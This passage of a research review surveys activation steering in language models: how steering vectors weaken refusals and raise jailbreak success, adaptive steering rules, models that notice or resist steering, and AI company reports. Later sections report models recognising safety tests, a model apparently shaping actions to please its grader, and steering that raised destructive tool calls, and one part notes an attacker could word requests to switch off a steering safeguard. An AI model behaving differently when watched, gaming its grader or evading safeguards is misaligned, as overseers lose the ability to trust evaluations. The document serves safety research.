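| Contrastive activation addition | 0.04 / 0.77 / 0.23 | −0.41 / 4.14 / −0.05 |
| Add the main direction of variation among examples | −0.79 / 1.71 / 0.57 | 1.77 / 2.12 / 5.18 |
| Add the main direction among differences of random pairs | −0.31 / 0.19 / 0.89 | 7.05 / 1.40 / 8.70 |

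No method was best for every model and target, so a safety result for one method says little about another.

### Passing ability tests and failing under attack

In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé test more directly whether ability tests can miss a loss of safety. They steered models away from over-refusal, the habit of refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. Their general check covers fluency, knowledge and arithmetic. Their control check tests whether the model still refuses plain harmful requests, and their robustness check repeats those requests with jailbreaks.

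They compared five methods in four models, trying strengths from 0.5 to 4 for the methods that add a vector. The table shows results for a method designed to protect proper refusals. It finds a direction for mistaken refusals, takes out the part that overlaps with a direction for refusing harmful requests, and removes what is left from the model's activations. Each cell gives the score without and with steering.

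| Model | Answers harmless requests that sound dangerous | MMLU | GSM8K | Safe on plain harmful requests | Safe under jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% → 93% | 55% → 54% | 45% → 47% | 97% → 94% | 55% → 30% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 84% → 91% | 62% → 60% | 19% → 17% | 88% → 93% | 60% → 48% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% → 96% | 49% → 51% | 31% → 35% | 95% → 96% | 92% → 83% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 63% → 72% | 29% → 29% | 0% → 0% | 92% → 96% | 60% → 50% |

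No ability score fell by more than 2 points, so every model would meet a 3-point capability budget on measured accuracy. With only 500 questions per test, however, a cautious bound on the drop may exceed 3 points. Gemma's arithmetic score is uninformative because the model rarely gave its answers in the required format. Three of the four models became safer on plain harmful requests, but all four became less safe under jailbreaks, by 9 to 25 points.

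The mean-difference vector did slightly more damage. It lowered Llama 3.1 8B's safety under jailbreaks from 55% to 27% and its MMLU score by 7 points.

### Vectors built for harmless aims

Xiong and colleagues used only harmless examples to build two steering vectors, one to make models more compliant and one to make them answer in JSON. Both worked as intended. Compliance steering cut refusals of harmless requests from 18% to 1% in Gemma 7B, and JSON steering raised the share of valid JSON answers from 61% to 74% in Llama 2 7B.

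Both vectors also weakened refusals on 400 harmful requests. With no jailbreak, compliance steering raised attack success in Llama 3 8B from 2% to 38.5%, and JSON steering raised it in Llama 2 from 0% to 11.5%. Under a strong automated attack, Llama 2's rate rose from 77% to 95% with compliance steering and to 89% with JSON steering. The conference version by Xiong and colleagues adds vectors for truthfulness and reasoning, and reports attack success above 80% in some tests. That figure means little without a baseline, since the strong attack on Llama 2 succeeded 77% of the time even without steering. Compliance steering also raised the success rates of two weaker attacks, from 10% to 20% and from 20% to 34%, but each was tested on only 50 requests, so these increases could be due to chance.

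Two choices probably enlarged the effect of compliance steering. The vector is defined as the reverse of a refusal direction, and the researchers chose its strength, about 1.3 at each of nine layers, partly because the model then refused few questions from a harmful set. A developer who wanted to keep those refusals would have chosen a different strength. JSON steering is a fairer example of a harmless aim, because it has no obvious connection to refusal and acts at a single layer. *MetaSteer* (2026), which introduces another steering method, also reports that its method can weaken refusals in some contexts.

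### How the damage grows with strength

In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) steered three models toward or away from accepting correction, seeking power and self-awareness, and measured attack success at six steering strengths. The table shows the change in attack success in percentage points, averaged over plain requests and six kinds of jailbreak.

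| Strength α | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | +9.0 | −11.5 | −5.7 |
| −1.0 | +3.4 | −7.6 | −5.0 |
| −0.5 | +0.3 | −4.1 | −3.3 |
| 0.5 | +2.0 | +5.2 | +8.2 |
| 1.0 | +11.0 | +10.5 | +17.8 |
| 1.5 | +23.9 | +14.2 | +25.6 |

For positive strengths, the damage in both Qwen models is nearly proportional to α, with no threshold separating safe strengths from unsafe ones. Halving the strength therefore roughly halves the damage, but it also halves the intended effect if that effect is proportional too.

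In Llama, the damage grows much faster, from a rise of 2 points at α = 0.5 to 24 points at α = 1.5. Linear extrapolation from the first figure would predict only 6 points. Steering in either direction made Llama less safe, so reversing the vector would not have helped.

### Overlap with refusal directions

The leading explanation is that steering vectors happen to point partly against the direction a model uses for refusal. Li, Fastowski and colleagues tested this in an earlier study from the same group, *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026), using six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They estimated a refusal direction by subtracting the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones. They then compared each steering vector's cosine similarity with this direction to the change in attack success per unit of steering strength α, which ranged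 from −1.5 to 1.5.

In five models, steering vectors that pointed against the refusal direction raised attack success, and vectors that pointed along it lowered attack success. The cosine between a vector and the refusal direction explained 85% to 91% of the variation in attack success between vectors. In the smallest model, Qwen2.5 3B, it explained 2%. These results are for the type of jailbreak that showed the clearest effect. The statistics for Qwen2.5 3B imply that each comparison used only about nine vectors. With so few, a measured correlation of −0.93 is compatible with a true correlation of −0.70.

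Overlap seems to explain only part of the side effect. When Li and colleagues removed the overlapping part of the vector, the average change in attack success shrank by only 11% to 25%, depending on the model. Li and Kasneci obtained a similar result at α = 1. The table shows average attack success, with a last row for a correction that Li and Kasneci developed.

| Condition | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B |
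|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| Original vector | 12.5% | 35.0% | 26.8% |
| Refusal direction removed from the vector | 10.8% | 33.6% | 18.8% |
| Learned correction | 2.3% | 15.7% | 7.5% |

The results from Goyal and Daumé support the same conclusion. Their protective method removes the overlap with proper refusals by design, but all four models became easier to jailbreak.

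A high correlation is compatible with a weak effect of removal. The estimated direction may resemble several others that matter for safety, and so predict the damage without causing all of it. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) finds that even five directions together do not capture refusal in general contexts. Later layers may also rebuild the part that the researchers removed. A cosine near zero therefore does not prove that a vector is safe.

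Two other explanations concern the inputs. Goyal and Daumé found that harmful requests with jailbreaks produce activations close to those of harmless requests, so steering a model toward answering harmless requests may also affect its response to jailbroken ones. Xiong and colleagues suggest that steering makes harmful requests look harmless to the model. In a two-dimensional projection of Llama 3's activations, compliance steering moved 61% of harmful requests to the harmless side of a boundary, and JSON steering moved 58%. But refusals of harmful questions fell from 86% to 30% with compliance steering and only to 83% with JSON steering, so crossing the boundary does not predict whether the model will refuse. Xiong and colleagues call the projection illustrative.

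### Repairs and their limits

The learned correction shows that developers can avoid much of the damage. Li and Kasneci search for a direction to subtract from the steering vector while limiting both the loss of the intended effect and any increase in refusals of harmless requests. The corrected vectors kept 88% to 113% of the original effect on average, depending on the model. For every attack and strength tested, including three kinds of attack that the search had not used, attack success was at most 4.6 points above the unsteered level, and it was often well below that level.

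They describe this as removing a harmful component, but the procedure can also add a push toward refusal that the original vector lacked. It subtracts the vector's component along a freely chosen direction and then restores the vector's length, which can turn the vector by any angle below 90 degrees. An added push toward refusal could explain why attack success in both Qwen models fell below the unsteered level.

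The correction made Llama refuse more harmless borderline requests, by up to 4.2 points compared with the original vectors. When the researchers dropped the limit on such refusals for one Llama vector, they rose 13 points above the unsteered level. Each vector also needs its own search, which takes 90 minutes or more on one graphics processor. A shortcut that reused the average of three learned directions on a new sycophancy vector only partly worked, reducing the rise in attack success from 10.6 points to 4.7.

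Xiong and colleagues had some success with a simpler repair. They added harmful requests paired with refusals to the examples used to build the compliance vector. In Llama 3, this reduced attack success on plain requests from 36% to 5%, close to the 4% without steering. Under the strong attack, the success rate fell from 93% to 76%, compared with 73% without steering.

In tests by Siu and colleagues, conditional steering, which edits activations only on selected inputs, reduced many side effects. But Llama still answered some harmful requests when steered this way against one kind of hallucination.

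An overseer needs to know a steered model's final level of safety as well as how much steering changed it, because models start at different levels. Steering made Llama 3.2 3B less safe under jailbreaks, but at 83% it was still far safer than the unsteered Llama 3.1 8B at 55%. The starting level also depends on how it is measured. On the same harmful benchmark, unsteered Llama 3's refusal rate was 25% according to one automatic judge and 86% according to another.

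None of these experiments used a model larger than 32 billion parameters, and most used models with 2 to 14 billion. Li and colleagues found that attack success depended more steeply on overlap in larger Qwen models. But they compared raw strengths, so longer steering vectors could explain some of the trend.

### Can a capability range stand in for a safety range?

In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of score across a range of strengths. They studied a variant that adds the vector while a model trains on new data and removes it afterwards, so that training doesn't need to build an unwanted trait into the weights. As they raised the strength from 0 to 3, MMLU varied by at most 2.1 points in each test series.

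Safety changed far more. With a hallucination vector, attack success on one benchmark fell from 61% to 22% in Llama 3.1 8B, from 72% to 4% in Qwen2.5 7B and from 91% to 6% in Qwen2.5 14B. Much of this improvement may only have undone harm from the training data, which seems to have weakened refusals by itself. With a sycophancy vector, attack success on that benchmark was unchanged at 48% in Qwen2.5 14B, but the model's compliance with unsafe requests on another benchmark rose from 42% to 59%. Each result comes from a single run, so small differences are unreliable, but the changes reported here are large.

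MMLU scores stayed flat both when steering strengthened refusals and when it weakened them, so developers cannot infer which steering strengths are safe from which ones preserve capability. They can use the range that preserves capability as an outer limit, but within it they have to measure safety separately, on several benchmarks and with jailbreaks. For some vectors, they may find no acceptable strength. In Li and Kasneci's tests, average attack success had already risen in all three models at α = 0.5, the lowest positive strength they tried.

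## Experiments with strength that adapts to the input

A fixed steering strength gives every input the same push, even though some inputs start further from the wanted behaviour than others. Suppose a model answers honestly once its activation extends at least 5 units along an honesty direction. A prompt that starts at 4 needs a push of 1, while one that starts at −1 needs a push of 6. A fixed push of 3 is more than the first needs and too weak for the second. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) notes that a single strength often works poorly across varied inputs, and that finding a good one usually requires generating complete answers at many strengths.

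Adaptive rules set the steering strength from a measurement, as gain scheduling does in an aircraft, and can fail in similar ways. The measurement may be wrong on inputs unlike the calibration data, steering may change the measurement, and the strength may change faster than anyone has tested.

### How repeated pushes add up

At each new token, attention reads stored results from all earlier tokens. If an operator steers every token, steering affects the 200th token both directly and through the 199 steered tokens before it. Also, once steering has produced a word, that word may become more likely to appear again.

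Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, steered Gemma 2 models toward step-by-step reasoning, and a constant push often made them repeat a single word, such as "Since". Xie instead reduced the strength with each generated token t, counting from zero:

αₜ = α / (1 + ωt)^k

With α = 600, ω = 1 and k = 3, the strength is 600 at the first token, 75 at the second and below 1 by the ninth.

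Damage can also build up over a conversation. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, system prompts told Llama 3.3 70B to be dishonest or dismissive, and the researchers steered it back toward honesty or compassion. A second, unsteered copy played the user for 5 turns in 20 honesty scenarios and 10 turns in 40 emotional conversations. Steering at a constant strength maintained the wanted trait throughout. But it made the model repeat more of its earlier phrases and sentences than two adaptive methods did, and the model's answers became less coherent over the emotional conversations. Repetition also grows without steering, but in the honesty test one of the adaptive methods produced barely more of it than the unsteered model did.

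The effects of repeated steering edits do not always accumulate. *VERS* (2026) steers reasoning models only at paragraph breaks, which make up 3% to 5% of tokens. To check for accumulation, the researchers ran 789 finished answers through the model with and without the edits, keeping the text the same. The edits strongly changed the prediction right after each break but had very little effect on other predictions. Because the text was fixed, this test covers accumulation through stored activations but not through the words that steering changes.

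### Rules that measure every token

Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, train a simple classifier at each steered layer to distinguish toxic from neutral sentences. Their method, DSAS, multiplies each push by the classifier's score g, which lies between 0 and 1. With an ordinary steering vector, the rule is

h → h + g(h) × αv

At α = 2, a token that scores 0.9 receives a push of 1.8v, and one that scores 0.05 receives 0.1v. The classifiers need only 32 toxic and 32 neutral sentences.

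The table shows the share of toxic continuations when each method is allowed to raise perplexity on Wikipedia text by at most 5% and lower the MMLU score by at most 3% of its original value. For each model, the last column gives the best result among three earlier adaptive methods.

| Model | No steering | Constant push | Same vector with DSAS | Best earlier adaptive method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
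| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 25.5% | 13.7% | 8.6% | 11.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 18.5% | 4.5% | 3.5% | 4.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 29.4% | 14.2% | 9.8% | 11.1% |

Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues chose each steering strength using the same scores they report, so all the steered results probably overstate performance somewhat. In one example, they steered a model away from bananas and gave it the opening of a story about an old man in a forest. Steering with a constant strength turned the story into a passage about computer code, while with DSAS the model continued the story even at twice that strength. On a prompt about a monkey eating bananas, DSAS removed the bananas, but the model continued with nonsense about text files.

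Other rules measure p, the distance an activation extends along a direction v of length 1. The two adaptive methods in the multi-turn study leave a token alone if p is at or above a boundary m, which a classifier learns from good and bad answers. Below the boundary, the first method moves p to a target t, a typical value for good answers. The second, mirror projection, reflects p across the boundary:

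target projection: h → h + (t − p)v

mirror projection: h → h + 2α(m − p)v

Activation capping works similarly but only brings p up to a floor τ:

h → h + max(τ − p, 0)v

The table compares the three pushes when m and τ are both 2, t is 5 and α is 1.

| Measured p | Target projection | Mirror projection | Activation capping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 1.9 | 3.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 2.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

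On MASK, a benchmark that tests whether models lie, target projection raised Llama 3.3 70B's honesty score from 53.6% to 81.2%, and mirror projection raised it to 75.5%. Mirror projection preserved the model's other abilities best. A constant push lowered scores on all three ability benchmarks, even at the strengths chosen for the best balance of honesty and coherence.

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, introduced activation capping. The researchers had three models play 275 characters, such as a bard, a ghost and a consultant, and averaged the activations for each. The Assistant Axis is the model's average activation when it answers as itself, minus the average over the characters it fully acted out. A low p therefore suggests that the model has left its usual role.

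Lu and colleagues set the floor at the 25th percentile of the values they recorded, which is close to the assistant's average. They capped 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. On 1,100 jailbreaks that ask a model to play a harmful character, capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four tests of ability. These jailbreaks worked 65% to 89% of the time without capping, so at least a quarter would still succeed with it. Lu and colleagues chose the layers and the floor using these same tests, then checked the choice only in case studies of individual conversations.

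### Deciding before the answer begins

Some methods take their main measurement at the last token of the prompt. D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, steer models that accept images and video. From text requests, they compute one average activation for requests the model accepts and another for requests it refuses. The refusal direction v points from the first average to the second. If p is positive, their method, MARS, applies

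h → h + rv

where r is the distance from the activation to the nearer of the two averages. If these lie 5 and 8 away, the push has length 5. While the model writes, MARS steers only the first generated token.

In Qwen3-VL 8B, this raised refusals to describe unsafe images from 14.2% to 78.5%, and refusals of safe images from 0.1% to 2.2%. AdaSteer, an earlier method designed for text, reached only 18.6% on unsafe images. Four of the five models kept their scores on visual exam questions. The fifth, Qwen3.5 9B, fell from 50.8% to 38.2% on one exam and from 35.6% to 24.5% on another. A test of refusals on safe images would have missed this damage, because the model refused only 0.6% of them.

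COBRAS, the method in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, includes a gate that weakens steering on unfamiliar prompts. It scores how well the examples used to build the steering rule cover a new prompt, then finds the share R of reference prompts that have better coverage. The gate is

g = min(1, (1 − R)/(1 − c))

where the user chooses the cutoff c. With c = 0.9, steering has full strength up to R = 0.9, half strength at R = 0.95 and none at R = 1. The model keeps this value of g for the whole answer. A second factor, recalculated for each token, reduces the push if the activation already points in the wanted direction.

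The researchers fitted COBRAS to TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common false answers. In Llama 3.1 8B, it raised the truthfulness score, which also rewards informative answers, from 43.0% to 68.1%, compared with 63.5% for the best competing method. The share of answers that were informative fell from 97.6% to 84.9%. When the researchers added a simpler version of the gate to four methods, including COBRAS, accuracy on MMLU and GSM8K returned close to the unsteered level, but the truthfulness score fell by 1.8 to 4.5 points. The gate preserved accuracy mainly by detecting that the MMLU and GSM8K questions were unfamiliar and weakening the steering, so the result doesn't show that full-strength steering is harmless on them.

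Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, use no measurement of the input. They steer the last token of the prompt, or a span of five tokens starting there, and then stop:

h → h + αv for the first one or five tokens, and h → h afterwards

Under simplifying assumptions, they show that a strong push at one token can approximate weaker pushes at several. The strength of the single push must equal the strength of each weaker push times the total attention on the steered tokens, divided by the attention on the one token. If a model pays equal attention to four tokens, one push of strength 2 can approximate four pushes of strength 0.5.

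Zhu and Zhu tested four models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters on safety, sentiment, politeness and the format of final answers in mathematics. Short steering often kept much of the effect of steering every token and did less damage to other abilities. The effect on format lasted through the model's reasoning to the final answer, long after steering had stopped. In OLMo 3 7B, they also compared short steering with gradual decay and with two rules that adapt the strength. Some of these alternatives controlled behaviour better, but none was consistently better on both control and ability. When they tested how long to steer, their selection rule allowed a loss of up to 20% of the original ability score, so many of the settings could exceed a 3-point capability budget.

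### When the measurement is wrong

A steering direction may still work on new inputs when its threshold does not. The honesty direction from Llama 3.3 70B also worked on a copy of the model that had become less honest after further training on risky financial advice. Target projection raised that copy's MASK score from 46.2% to 79.4%. But in Llama, activations on neutral text lie near or below the honesty boundary, which is why target projection caused the 16-point MMLU loss already described. Mirror projection uses the same boundary but did less damage because it barely moves activations just below it.

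Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, found a similar problem with activation capping. They built an Assistant Axis in each of 31 languages in Qwen3 32B and compared activations from ordinary answers with the cap's floor, which was set in English. Only the English average lay above the floor, so a cap calibrated in English would raise the average ordinary activation in all 30 other languages, most strongly in those with little text online. The axes also differed, with cosine similarities to the English axis ranging from 0.38 for Swahili to 0.91 for Spanish. Yet strong steering along the English axis reduced harmful answers about as much as steering along a language's own axis. Yoo and colleagues did not test how the cap changes answers in other languages.

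Images create a larger shift. In the models that D'Incà and colleagues studied, almost any image, safe or not, moved activations toward refusal. MARS corrects for this by subtracting the average activation on randomly coloured images. Without the correction, Molmo2 8B refused 99.2% of safe images.

The effect of a bad measurement depends on the rule that sets the steering strength. If the DSAS classifier can't distinguish toxic text from neutral text, its scores stay near 0.5 and every token is steered at about half strength. The COBRAS gate reduces steering when the measurement is bad, which protects the model's abilities but could remove a safeguard. For example, if an operator steers a model to refuse dangerous requests, an attacker might turn the steering off by wording a request in an unfamiliar way. The COBRAS experiments did not include such an attack.

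### Feedback and sudden changes

DSAS fits its classifiers to unsteered activations, but when the model runs, every steered layer after the first receives activations changed by earlier steering. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues argue that this limits the steering, since an activation that has moved away from toxicity gets a lower score. As a check, they trained another version on steered activations, and it performed about as well. The two versions also differ in other ways, so the comparison is only indirect evidence that the mismatch does little harm. Activation capping has the same feedback from layer to layer. Like CLABS, a projection method that acts at a single layer affects its later measurements only through the words the model writes.

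Under some rules, a small change in the measurement p can make the strength jump. In the table of pushes, target projection adds 3.1 at p = 1.9 and nothing at p = 2.1, while mirror projection and capping shrink to zero at the threshold. MARS adds its full radius however slightly p exceeds zero. If p hovers around the threshold, target projection could alternate between large pushes and none from one token to the next. MARS can't alternate within an answer, but two nearly identical prompts could get pushes of very different strength.

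The signal can also change quickly. Lu and colleagues simulated conversations of up to 15 turns and predicted the model's position on the Assistant Axis from the user's latest message. The message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in position but only 10% of the variation in the change from the previous turn. The position therefore depends mostly on the latest message and does not meet the slow-variable condition for safe gain scheduling. Emotional disclosures and discussions of the model's own nature moved it away from its usual role, while coding questions kept it there.

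None of these groups deliberately made the signal alternate in their main experiments. The multi-turn study came closest, but each of its conversations kept to one theme. A harder test would use a document that switches between abusive quotations and neutral commentary every few words, and would compare the result with text steered at a constant strength equal to the adaptive method's average.

### Which trust regions check their predictions

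D'Incà and colleagues call the sphere of radius r a "trust region" because a step of that length could reach one of the two averages. But MARS always takes the full step along the refusal direction, which need not lead to either average. It also doesn't predict the step's effect, so there is no prediction to compare with a measurement, and r only limits the step's size. An activation far from both averages gets a longer push, when it should get a shorter one because it is less familiar.

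Activation capping limits where an activation may lie along one direction, and the COBRAS gate measures how familiar a prompt is. COBRAS also steers in small steps and recalculates the direction after each one, as a trust-region method would, but it accepts every step without checking the result. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* proposes predicting, before the model finishes its answer, whether steering will succeed. That prediction could serve as the one a trust region needs, if the operator also compared it with the outcome and reduced the strength when it was wrong.

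### Models that recover from a push or notice it

The effect of steering at a constant strength can change partway through an answer. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday subjects while steering them toward unrelated topics. In one case, Llama 3.3 70B began answering a question about probability by describing body positions, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and turned to probability. A judge model scored the first attempt at 0 out of 100 and the second at 75.

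Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4% of steered answers and improved in 3.8%. The smaller models improved in fewer than 1%. None of the 7,892 unsteered answers contained a restart. These figures include only openly stated restarts, so they exclude any silent recovery. Recovery was most common at intermediate strengths, because weak steering left little to correct and strong steering produced repetition.

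Off-topic text alone can make the model restart its answer, and continued steering makes the correction harder. McKenzie and colleagues took answers in which the steered model had recovered and gave their off-topic openings to an unsteered copy. The copy corrected itself in 7% to 13.5% of cases, while the steered model did so in 2% to 3% in a matched comparison. About 95% of the copy's corrections succeeded, compared with about 50% under steering.

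Having on-topic text in the context only partly explains how the steered model stays on topic after correcting itself. Steered continuations scored 8.7 with no opening text and 30.4 after an ordinary on-topic opening of matching length, while the text the model wrote after its own correction scored 54.5. The wording of the correction might help more than an ordinary opening, or later layers might counteract the steering.

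An instruction to stop and return to the subject raised restarts from 7.4% to 31.7%. Such restarts could also undo useful steering, although McKenzie and colleagues did not test safety steering. Tests of steered models should therefore score complete answers, because scoring only the first few sentences could overstate the lasting effect.

Other researchers have steered models with a vector for a concept and asked them whether they detect an injected thought. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models sometimes do. Detection depends on the layer and the steering strength. In Gemma 3 27B, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found the best detection at layer 37 and a strength of 4. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) found that answers from Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B became less coherent as steering strength increased.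 Its detection rates exclude incoherent answers, so they don't cover all the output of a strongly steered model.

Steering can also bias a model toward answering "yes", even to unrelated questions. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B at 40 combinations of layer and strength. Steering made the model favour "yes" when it was asked about an injected thought, but also when it was asked questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater. This general shift toward "yes" explained the entire effect. Larger models may differ, but any claim that a model detects injected thoughts needs a control with unrelated questions.

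*Latent Introspection* (2026) steered Qwen2.5-Coder 32B while it read earlier text and stopped before it wrote anything, and the model could still detect the earlier steering. Setting the strength to zero therefore does not immediately restore the unsteered state, because the stored activations that steering changed can still affect later tokens.

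## What AI companies report from steering their own models

Steering requires access to a model's activations, so outside researchers can steer only models whose weights are public. For closed models such as Anthropic's Claude, the evidence must come from the company that built them. Company reports cover far more capable models than the published sweeps do, but in much less detail. Most of the more detailed company reports come from Anthropic, which has steered Claude in a public demonstration and in tests before release. It has also described steering as a safeguard in a live product.

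### A public demonstration and an early range

For 24 hours in May 2024, anyone could talk to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* (2024), a steered version of Claude 3 Sonnet. Researchers had used a sparse autoencoder to find millions of features in the model, and they increased the strength of the one for the Golden Gate Bridge. When asked how to spend $10, the model suggested driving across the bridge and paying the toll. The demonstration showed that steering could transform a commercial model, but it did not test whether the model's other abilities survived.

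That October, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) reported a systematic test of the same model. The researchers steered it with 29 features related to social bias, over a range of steering factors, and measured both bias and general ability. Ability barely changed at factors between about −5 and 5, which they called a sweet spot. Outside that range, accuracy fell, in some cases until the model was unusable. Durmus (2024), *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"*, gives sample answers at different factors. At a factor of zero, for example, the model continued a sentence about a nurse with "she" in one answer and "he" in another.

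Steering within the sweet spot preserves the model's abilities but can still affect more than its target. For example, turning up a feature for awareness of gender bias also increased age bias. Claude 3 Sonnet is now far behind current models, but the study remains unusual because Anthropic published results for a whole range of steering strengths.

### Persona vectors at run time and during training

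Chen, Arditi and colleagues, some of them at Anthropic, published *Persona Vectors* in 2025. They worked with open models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, so their results are not evidence about Claude. Their method builds a steering vector from a short description of a trait, such as evil, sycophancy or a tendency to hallucinate. A language model writes one set of instructions that encourage the trait and another that discourage it, and the vector is the difference between the average activations under the two sets.

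The researchers then trained the models on data that made these traits stronger, and compared two ways to prevent the change:

- Steering at run time subtracts the vector while the finished model writes. This weakened the trait, but MMLU scores fell as the strength increased.
- Preventative steering, which Tang and colleagues later tested for side effects on safety, adds the vector only during training. This limited the growth of the trait and preserved MMLU scores better.

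Preventative steering also changes what has to be tested, because the finished model runs without any edit. Its activations are natural for its new weights, and the operator doesn't have to keep a steering strength within range during use. But the operator can no longer undo a bad choice by setting the strength to zero, and would have to retrain the model. Tang and colleagues also found that a good MMLU score is not enough to approve the result.

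### Suppressing a model's awareness of being tested

Before releasing a model, Anthropic publishes a system card, a report on the model's abilities and safety. Many of the tests in these cards use invented situations, which recent models often recognise as invented. In one test of Claude Mythos 5, a prescription for ten times the normal dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, was about to be dispensed automatically. The model's reasoning described this as "a classic agentic safety test" and discussed what the correct behaviour for the test would be. A model that behaves well in such a test may not do so in real use.

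Researchers can use steering to check whether a model behaves better because it believes it is being tested. They find a direction that represents this belief, suppress it and see whether the model behaves worse. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* described such experiments in September 2025. The tests included longer conversations with an automated auditor and honeypots, which are scenarios that give a model an apparent chance to misbehave unobserved. Suppressing the belief made misbehaviour somewhat more common in some of these tests. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about research priorities at Google DeepMind, Neel Nanda said this work influenced his team's change in research focus.

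Anthropic included a similar section in the card for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the company that awareness of testing was not yet distorting the test results much, but he predicted that later models would recognise tests more often and mention it less.

The newest card known to report steering is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, from June 2026. These are two versions of one model with the same weights but different safeguards. When researchers interfered with the model's reasoning about tests, the changes in behaviour were "generally limited". Anthropic gives this as one of four reasons it remains fairly confident that it can detect major problems. Another is that earlier Claude models behaved in real use much as the tests had led it to expect.

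If steering a model to be less aware that it is being tested changes its behaviour only slightly, the awareness may have had little influence on behaviour, or the steering may have left much of it in place. For example, if awareness prevents misbehaviour in 3% of tests and steering removes only a third of the awareness, misbehaviour might rise by just 1 percentage point. It is difficult to check how much awareness remains. Anthropic measured awareness by projecting activations onto contrastive vectors, translating activations into text and asking the model follow-up questions. The three measures were only weakly correlated, so steering that lowers one may leave the others high.

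### Steering against awareness of a grader

The same card has a more detailed steering experiment on a related problem. During training on coding tasks, another model often grades Claude's work. Anthropic found signs that Claude represented this grader internally without mentioning it, and these signs became more common as training went on. Usually the model seemed only to expect a grade, but in some cases it appeared to choose actions to please the grader.

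Anthropic tested whether this awareness affected behaviour in five steps:

1. Record the activations at the final colon of a short prompt stating that the assistant is writing code.
2. Record them again for three longer prompts. One adds that the work will be graded, and the other two add that the assistant is exploiting a model that acts as its judge.
3. Subtract each of these from the first, which gives three vectors that point away from grader awareness.
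4. Build a control vector in the same way from two sentences about a train, one in which it arrives at a station and one in which it leaves.
5. Steer at every layer, and measure behaviour on a random sample of the coding tasks that seemed most open to exploitation.

The researchers counted how often the model's messages to users flagged minor decisions as judgement calls, advertised its own good conduct, or declared that it had followed the instructions. Steering against grader awareness made all three less common. It also lowered the part of the training reward that depends on such behaviour, and the vector whose prompt described exploiting the judge most specifically lowered it most. Anthropic saw no serious increase in misaligned behaviour. The solutions themselves seemed largely unchanged, but the researchers did not measure this.

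Anthropic does not give a number for the steering strength in this experiment, and says only that it was low enough for any loss of output quality to be negligible. A low strength at every layer can still add up to a large push. If 50 layers each added 1% of the activation's length in the same direction, the additions would total half that length, assuming the length stayed constant.

The vectors are also simpler than those in much of the published research. Each comes from a single pair of prompts, as in Activation Addition. The prompts that mention a grader are longer than the one that doesn't, and they introduce words such as "training". A vector built from one pair could include any of these differences along with grader awareness. The three vectors had similar effects, which is somewhat reassuring, but all three pairs used the same short prompt without a grader.

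### Telling the model's behaviour from the effect of the push

Anthropic kept the steering strength low and compared the results with those from the control vector, to avoid mistaking the effects of disturbing the model for those of removing a belief. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of tests without steering, 6% when researchers suppress its awareness of being tested, and 5% when they add a meaningless vector. Disturbance alone could then explain 3 points of the 4-point increase. With 500 tests per condition, the remaining 1-point difference has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so it could easily be due to chance.

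A single control vector gives little idea of how much the effects of meaningless vectors vary. This is a reason to use many control vectors matched for side effects, as Raj and Luo and colleagues did.

As a second check, without steering, Anthropic rewrote some training prompts to look more like real use, and the three habits again became less common. But grader awareness fell only modestly, so something else about the prompts must also encourage the habits. The steering results still support the claim that grader awareness is one cause. Anthropic notes that it has not yet steered the model toward grader awareness to see whether exploitation increases. It also ran the whole analysis on a version of the model that differed from the released one in important ways.

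Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) from April describes steering Claude Mythos Preview with vectors for emotions. *Section 4b*, an outside summary of part of that card, reports that vectors for positive emotions raised the rate of destructive tool calls by about 4%, and vectors for negative emotions lowered it by 5% to 6%. Tool calls are commands that a model sends to other software, and a destructive one might delete files. Few people would have predicted from the labels that vectors for positive emotions would make a model more destructive. Effects this small are also hard to interpret without knowing how much meaningless vectors change the same rate.

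### A live product

There is little public evidence that companies steer models in live products. The clearest case concerns Claude Fable 5, and the company withdrew it within about two days.

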